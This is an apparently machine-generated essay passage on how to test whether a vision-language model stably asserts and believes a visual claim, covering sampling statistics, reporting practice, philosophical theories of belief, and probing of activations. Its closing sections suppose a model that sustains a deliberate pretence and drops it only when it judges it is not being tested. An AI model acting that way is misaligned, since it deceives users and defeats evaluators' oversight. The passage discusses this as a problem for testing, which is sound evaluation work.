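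With one answer per context, sixty yeses can't show how the remaining risk is spread. Perhaps 5% of contexts always produce a no, or perhaps every context produces a no 5% of the time. Repeating the question within a context can tell these apart, but it adds little to the evidence about other contexts. If m contexts have k answers each, and the correlation between two answers from the same context is ρ, the answers are worth about

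mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation is 0 if the context makes no difference and 1 if the answers within each context always agree while the contexts differ. Ten contexts with 30 answers each and a correlation of 0.5 give 300/15.5, or about 19. More repeats would hardly help, because ten contexts at that correlation can never be worth more than 20.

The next table shows four ways to allocate 300 questions. The last column gives the largest share of contexts that could always produce a reversal and still plausibly go undetected.

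| Contexts | Answers in each | Worth in independent answers, if ρ = 0.5 | Limit if no context reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 19 | 26% |
| 60 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 150 | 2 | 200 | 2% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |

If a tester gets 300 yeses from ten contexts, the data support a limit of 26%. They don't justify reporting 1%, because when every answer is yes, there is no variation from which to estimate ρ.

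The same reasoning applies to anything that stays constant throughout the test. If all 60 conversations run under one hidden system prompt, the tester has sampled only one system prompt. Putting n = 1 into the formula gives a limit of 95%, so the test provides almost no evidence about other system prompts. Similarly, 60 contexts that one model wrote from six outlines are closer to six independent samples than to 60.

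The limit holds only for the population the tester sampled. Suppose the reversal rate is 1% in ordinary chat and 40% when the model writes vlog scripts. If scripts make up 2% of conversations, the overall rate is about 1.8%, and a sample of 60 has about a one-in-three chance of containing no reversals. The tester would then correctly report a rate below 5%, but a company that builds a scriptwriting application for vloggers would see a rate of 40%.

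### Sampling, searching and logs

Random sampling estimates the failure rate but usually misses rare failures. A tester can search for those by trying the contexts that seem most likely to reverse the model's answer and building on what works.

The two figures can differ widely. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested five open models and found that a single small change to the image altered the answer between 4% and 9% of the time, but that at least one of 27 changes altered it for between 23% and 52% of the images. The lower figures are closer to what users would experience if their photographs varied in the same ways, while the higher ones are closer to what a determined person could bring about. A report that presents one figure as the other will mislead readers.

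A successful search proves that a reversal exists, but doesn't show how often users will encounter it. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because it depends on the searcher's skill and patience. It is still more informative than testing the same number of random contexts if the aim is to find out whether someone could deliberately talk the model out of its claim about the cup.

Logs of real use contain the right mixture of tasks, users and hidden instructions, and in most of them nobody was testing the model. But a log that records what the model said about a user's table doesn't show what was on it, unless the photograph is there for someone to check. It also never includes the same table without the cup for comparison. Outside testers rarely have access to a company's logs and may have to rely on conversations that volunteers donate. Each person tends to use the model in the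 same few ways, so 200 conversations from 20 people do not provide 200 independent contexts.

The methods work best together. A tester can draw donated conversations at random, insert the photograph and the question at a natural point, and collect the model's next reply. This gives a rate under conditions close to real use, for a scene whose contents the tester knows. A separate search can then start from the conversations in which the model came closest to saying no. The tester should keep the search results out of the rate because the search selects contexts in which the model is likely to fail.

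### What to report

Researchers who report that a model stably asserts "There is a red cup on the table" should give enough detail for readers to see which contexts the result covers and to repeat the test as far as the service allows. The entries below are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and exact wording | "Is there a red cup on the table? Answer 'yes', 'no' or 'can't tell'." |
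| Boundary of the stimulus | The photograph as sent, 1,000 by 750 pixels; everything else is context |
| Model and dates | Dated version, through the programming interface, 1 to 5 December, at varied hours |
| Context that the tester fixed | Full system prompt, default temperature, no stored memory |
| Context that the tester could not see | Company instructions, image processing, batching and cache |
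| Population of contexts | 60 conversations drawn at random from 4,000, each from a different donor |
| Changes treated as irrelevant | A list that three people agreed on before the test |
| Result | 60 yeses, one per context; reversal rate below 5% with 95% confidence |
| Same contexts, cup removed | 60 noes |
| Deliberate search | Three reversals in 200 attempts, with the full text of each |
| Voiced suspicion of a test | Seven of 60 replies |

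The row with the cup removed is the reversal test. Without it, the 60 yeses would mean little. The last row gives only a minimum for how often the model suspected a test, because a model can suspect one without saying so, and some services hide the reasoning where it might say so. If the tester also reports a single stability score, such as C3, the report should include the yes-rates behind it.

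## Whether a stable answer shows a belief

Suppose a model says yes in 60 conversations with the red cup on the table and no in the same 60 with the cup removed. It stably asserts that there is a red cup, at least in conversations of that kind. Many people would add that it believes so. Their argument has four steps:

1. The model's verdicts on "There is a red cup on the table" follow the scene, survive irrelevant changes and fit its other answers.
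2. The belief that there is a red cup predicts those verdicts well, and better than any simpler explanation does.
3. If a belief predicts a system's behaviour well, the system has that belief.
4. Therefore, the model believes that there is a red cup on the table.

Experiments can test the claims about verdicts and predictions. The link between predicting behaviour and having a belief needs a philosophical argument.

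### How much instability a belief can survive

No model's verdicts are perfectly stable, but a lapse is strong evidence against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. Sceptics often take a lapse as evidence that the model never had the belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this reasoning to a tutor's doubts about a student who does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, and who may have cheated or memorised the answers. Some lapses have other explanations. Language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not letters. People make comparable slips. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

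A tester can likewise excuse a model that misses a red cup after the service has shrunk the cup to a few pixels. The tester should then send a larger picture to check whether size was the problem. Otherwise any failure could be excused, and no result could count against the belief. A poor view can't explain why models reported two ears on a clearly visible four-eared rabbit.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, and they sketch two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, which fits the view that the speaker is a single conversation. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This second reply also makes it harder to infer belief from stable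 answers, because a model with such a goal could consistently give an answer it doesn't believe.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

*Interpretationism* holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and beliefs and desires explain it best, whatever goes on inside. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the usefulness of such explanations with the example of someone buying a coffee. Explaining the purchase in terms of the person's cells would be far more complicated than saying that the person wants coffee and thinks this is the way to get it, and it would not be accurate enough to justify the added complexity. A list of everything a network computes while it processes an image of the kitchen table has the same drawback.

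Donald Davidson's version starts from *radical interpretation*. Like Quine's linguist, the interpreter has only a speaker's remarks and their circumstances, and must work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time. If someone says "Gavagai" with no rabbit in sight, the word may not mean "rabbit" or the speaker may be mistaken. Davidson's solution is a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes at first that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true. Herrmann and Levinstein add that this assumption should cover obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and not monetary policy. A red cup in plain view is obvious enough for the assumption to apply.

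The interpreter also has to work out what the speaker wants. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. So if the model aims to answer truthfully, a "yes" suggests that it believes there is a cup, but if it aims to mislead, the same answer suggests that it believes there is no cup.

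In the latent-belief results, one number per case predicted the stronger models' ratings, bets and decisions, which is the kind of evidence interpretationists look for. But a false belief can predict behaviour as well as a true one. A model that guesses from the room, and bets accordingly, would count as believing that there is a red cup in every kitchen. The reversal test would show that this belief doesn't depend on the cup, but not that the model has no belief.

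*Representationalists*, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think good predictions are not enough without an internal state that represents the cup and has the right role in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open on either view. They find it natural to say that a coding agent, which plans, tests its work and revises the plan over many steps, has beliefs about the code. But the agent's goals come from the user's prompt, and its behaviour may reflect a mix of influences from training and instructions rather than one coherent set of desires.

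Chalmers avoids the dispute by using the term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that there is a red cup if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes there is one. Replacing "belief" with "quasi-belief" makes the third step of the argument true by definition. The concept is enough for many practical purposes, such as predicting whether a model that controls a cleaning robot will send it to fetch the cup.

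Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that by this standard ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' remarks into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about them. The requirement that a belief or desire explain behavior better than simpler accounts do answers much of this objection, because a few rules for rearranging sentences predict ELIZA's replies better than any desire does. Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model's quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs. That seems right for at least some questions. For example, calling a false statement a lie implies that the speaker believes otherwise, and attributing a quasi-belief to the speaker doesn't establish that.

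### Could the answers mean nothing?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would object to a much earlier step in the argument. They hold that a model's "yes" has no meaning, so it cannot assert anything. In their view, words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, which language models can't have.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, a woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," thinking it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" means here. They extend the point to all words, because sounds and marks have no meaning of their own and a speaker has to connect them with one of many sets of conventions. The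 intention need not be conscious. Sita has it if her thought about the animal explains why she said "bat".

They argue that a model can't have such an intention, for several reasons. Tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning. The model uses the same list of numbers for "bat" whether the word refers to the animal or the club. And training teaches the model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it acquires would be about which tokens go together.

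The point about "bat" applies only to the numbers that the network starts with. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer updates the numbers for a token using the tokens around it, so "bat" in a sentence about caves soon differs from "bat" in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also rely on the premise that models learn from text alone and have no information about the things words refer to. This premise is false of a vision-language model, which receives the photograph and changes its answer when the cup is removed. They could still say that the network cannot tell whether its numbers encode words, pictures or proteins, but nerve cells don't label their signals either.

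Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer three other replies:

- A model may inherit the reference of a name such as "Peano" from the people who wrote its training text. They answer that borrowing a name takes an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark hasn't borrowed its reference.
- The meaning of "and" may consist in the inferences it allows, such as from "A and B" to "A". They answer that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern without meaning "and".
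- A model's text may derive its meaning from human writing, as a photocopy does, which is a comparison that Lederman and Mahowald explore. They answer that a photocopier preserves what the author wrote, and a language model doesn't.

The answer about photocopies is persuasive for new sentences about a table that nobody has written about. The answer about "Napoleon" depends on the claim that models have no intentions of the required kind. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, such an intention amounts to a thought that explains what the speaker says, so evidence about what causes a model's words could count against that claim.

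Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, and "the model asserts" is only a figure of speech, the tests of the red cup would still work. We could still predict from the photograph whether the model outputs "yes" or "no", just as we can predict a thermometer's reading from the temperature, although the thermometer doesn't mean anything by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a model's output by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it.

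Even if a model's words were meaningless, that would not show that the model has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. That person has beliefs, whether or not the sentences mean anything when they say them.

### What "gavagai" leaves open

Quine argues that a linguist can match a speaker's verdicts on the whole sentence "Gavagai" with our verdicts on "Rabbit" and still not know whether the word refers to rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits, or brief stages in the lives of rabbits. Any scene that shows one of these shows the others, so the speaker's yes and no answers will be the same whichever one the word refers to.

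The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But the question uses the speaker's word for "the same", which also needs translating. If that word means "belongs with", a yes is just as consistent with "gavagai" meaning "rabbit part" as with it meaning "rabbit". The linguist can always compensate for a change in the translation of one word by adjusting the translation of another.

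Quine's thesis is the *indeterminacy of translation*. When applied to what words refer to, it is often called the *inscrutability of reference*. George (2014) explains in *Quine's Indeterminacy* that, for Quine, to say that another person's word refers to rabbits is just to say that an adequate translation pairs it with our word "rabbit". If several translations of "gavagai" fit all the speaker's possible behaviour, there is no hidden fact that makes only one of them right.

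A tester could therefore translate a model's "There is a red cup" as "There is an undetached part of a red cup". The reversal test can't rule this out, because removing the cup from the table also removes its parts. Asking the model in English whether it means whole cups won't help either, since the tester could reinterpret "whole" too.

Indeterminacy of translation applies to people as well as machines. In George's example, Quine has a neighbour, Smith, who uses English exactly as Quine does, and Quine still holds that Smith's "rabbit" allows other translations. "Rabbit" trivially refers to rabbits only in our own language. So someone who accepts that Smith believes there is a red cup can't use indeterminacy as a reason to deny that a model believes the same.

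It also does not affect verdicts on whole sentences, so a tester can still establish that a model and a group of people accept "There is a red cup on the table" in the same scenes.

George thinks Quine has the more basic problem of saying what assent is. Quine needs assent to be something anyone can observe, so it can't be private mental agreement. He suggests identifying it with activity in the speaker's muscles, including those used in speech, but George argues that this doesn't work either. With models too, anyone can observe that the reply is "yes", but this doesn't show that the model assented, because an actor can say "yes" on stage without assenting.

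### Reading beliefs with a probe

Carnap's structure analysis isn't feasible for large networks, but a *probe* can examine them in a more limited way. A probe is a small, separate program meant to read one property from a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers the network computes for each token at each layer.

To make a probe for the red cup, a tester shows the model many photographs, records its activations, and labels each set "cup" or "no cup". The probe learns to predict the label from the activations without seeing the photograph. A simple version calculates

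P(cup | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b. Together, the weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the more confident the probe is that there is a cup.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. Probes recovered the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

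But a model can contain information without believing it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that a probe's readings should be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to be right. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that passed this test on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were detecting something that matched truth only in the original sentences. A cup probe could fail the same way if all the photographs with cups came from brighter rooms.

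The second requirement is that the probe's readings be coherent, which includes staying the same when a sentence is reworded. Burns and colleagues used a form of coherence to search for a model's beliefs without labels. Herrmann and Levinstein found the method fragile and explain that many properties other than truth are just as coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners.

Uniformity requires one way of reading the activations to work across subjects. For the red cup, a probe trained on kitchen tables should also work on operating tables. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sentences could differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports more favourable results from later work, especially on larger models. One study found two directions,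 a general one for truth and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

The last requirement is that the model uses the representation to produce its output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by changing the activations so that a true statement should register as false, then checking whether the model's judgment changed. The vision-language model tested with masked objects seems not to meet this requirement, because its output didn't match what classifiers could read from its activations.

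### A blue banana that the model calls yellow

If a model calls a blue banana yellow, it may have failed to detect the colour, or it may have detected it and still answered with the colour bananas usually have. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on ten older open models with up to 72 billion parameters. It used 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour and 727 pictures in which the usual size relation between two objects was reversed.

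At the network's last layer, InternVL2-8B scored the visible colour above the usual one for 58% of the colour pictures, the lowest share among the ten models. LLaVA-OneVision and the largest Qwen2-VL reached 96%. Larger versions generally did better, and InternVL2 rose to 87% at 26 billion parameters.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then used probes to look for the visible colour inside the models. The probes' AUROC was already above 0.86 a tenth of the way through each network, and above 0.99 by the middle. Their confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to favour the visible colour or the usual one, with average differences below 0.03.

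They also measured how far the activations for the blue banana were from those for an ordinary yellow one. This distance barely predicted which pictures a model would get right (AUROC 0.528). In three of the four models where it differed significantly between right and wrong answers, it was larger for the wrong ones. So the wrong answers don't seem to come from a failure to register the picture.

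The evidence about colour itself is a little weaker. The distance reflects every difference between the two pictures, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may pick up features that are only correlated with the colour. They also report that the final gap between the two colour words' scores predicts how often a model succeeds, with a correlation of 0.847 across seven models. This is unsurprising because they count a success when the visible colour has the higher final score.

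To test what causes the answer, they gave a model the picture of the blue banana and, partway through the computation, replaced some of its activations with those from the picture of the yellow one. They did this for 100 pictures in each of nine models. The table gives the range across the models.

| Activations replaced | Answers that changed from the visible colour to the usual one |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60–84% |
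| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

The activations for the image tokens clearly influence the answer, which is evidence that the model uses them. This also bears on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, because an internal state that carries information about the colour helps to explain why the model says "blue". They could deny that this state is a thought, but they would need a reason that doesn't depend on text-only training.

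The experiment is less informative about what goes wrong when a model answers "yellow". The replacement activations came from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" was the right answer for the picture the model was in effect processing. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues note that no answer changed from "yellow" to "blue", but there was no reason to expect activations from a yellow banana to cause that change.

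They also tried to correct the errors by pushing the activations of three models in the direction that separates altered pictures from ordinary ones. At the best settings, accuracy on 293 altered pictures rose by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. In the best case, 14 answers improved and three got worse. Some of the errors can therefore be corrected, but the push might simply make the models favour unusual colours, much as a shift in criterion makes them favour "yes". A tester could check this by applying the same push to pictures of ordinary bananas.

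The colour results mostly stayed the same when the question was reworded. In three models, eight versions of the question produced the same winning colour 93.9% of the time, and for 81.7% of the pictures the same colour won in all eight versions. But for size, agreement fell to between 48% and 54%, about what guessing would give, when the question asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger. The models may have been reacting to keywords, so the size results are weak evidence of what the models detected in the pictures.

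Suppose a model answers "yellow" under all eight wordings while a probe decodes "blue" from its activations. The model asserts that the banana is yellow, because an assertion is a claim a speaker puts forward for others to rely on, and "yellow" is the only claim that reaches the user. Likewise, a model that answers that there is no red cup does not assert that there is one, even if a probe can detect the cup from its activations.

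It is less clear what the model believes. An interpretationist would say it believes the banana is yellow if that belief also explains its other behaviour, such as betting on yellow and picking yellow paint to match the banana. A representationalist would ask whether the "blue" state guides any of the model's answers. If it guides only some of them, neither belief explains all the model's behaviour, and it may be wrong to insist that the model holds one or the other.

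Similarly, what a person perceives can conflict with what they believe. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Cells in the eye also respond differently to blue and yellow light, but nobody thinks those cells have beliefs. Colour information that a probe can read a tenth of the way through the network may be more like a signal from the eye than a judgment.

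### Behaviour and what lies behind it

Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers first study behaviour across many contexts. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and *accepting* it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Throughout a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance can guide behaviour, be fairly coherent and extend to many subjects, so a representation could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements and still not be a belief.

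Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance: beliefs respond to evidence and should stay the same when only the practical stakes change, while what someone accepts can vary with the stakes. In the red cup example, a tester can change the evidence by moving the jug that hides the cup, or change the stakes by raising the penalty for a wrong yes. The small models whose stated probabilities shifted when someone mentioned payoffs did badly on this kind of test. A probe that has learned only to separate "cup" from "no cup" could not have detected that shift.

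The labels also affect what a probe finds. Friedman and Duede note that probes of the Othello model gave very different results when researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Research on electric fish shows how behaviour can suggest the right question. Scientists studied the fish with electrical signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these resembled signals from other fish, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they used narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

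The opposing argument is that behaviour alone can't distinguish a belief from a sustained pretence. Suppose a model believes the table is bare but aims to make everyone think there is a red cup on it. It would answer yes to every wording of the question, give a high probability and accept the bets. It could even pass the reversal test by answering no whenever the tester removes the cup from a photograph.

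Bets reveal less about what models believe than about what people believe. A person who stands to win a dollar has a reason to bet on what they think is true. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Its bet is then just another answer, and a model that is pretending can fake it as easily as any other. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models, and they recommend examining the models' internals.

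An interpretationist can reply that a pretence that would never break down is no different from a belief. That is reasonable for a model that behaves in every possible situation as if there were a cup. But a tester sees only a sample of situations, and the model might drop the pretence only when it is confident that it isn't being tested. There is usually no reason to suspect such an elaborate deception about a cup in plain view, but the possibility is more serious when a model has something to gain from a false answer.

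Internal evidence could help here, but it is hard to interpret. If a model denies that there is a red cup while a probe of its activations indicates that there is one, the model may be lying, or it may be making an honest mistake, like a model that calls the blue banana yellow. The mismatch between the answer and the activations could look the same in both cases.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers need both behavioural and mechanistic evidence. Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal which one produced it. But researchers need behaviour to identify what needs explaining, to suggest possible mechanisms, and to see what happens when they change a network's activations.

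A tester could combine the two for the butler who insists that the table is bare. They would train a probe on tables with and without red cups in ordinary conversations, and check that it works for new rooms and wordings. If the probe still detects the cup while the butler denies it, the tester can change the model's reason for the denial, for example by ending the role-play or having the butler's employer ask for an honest inventory. A pretence should end when the reason for it disappears, while an honest mistake should remain until the tester offers a better view of the table.
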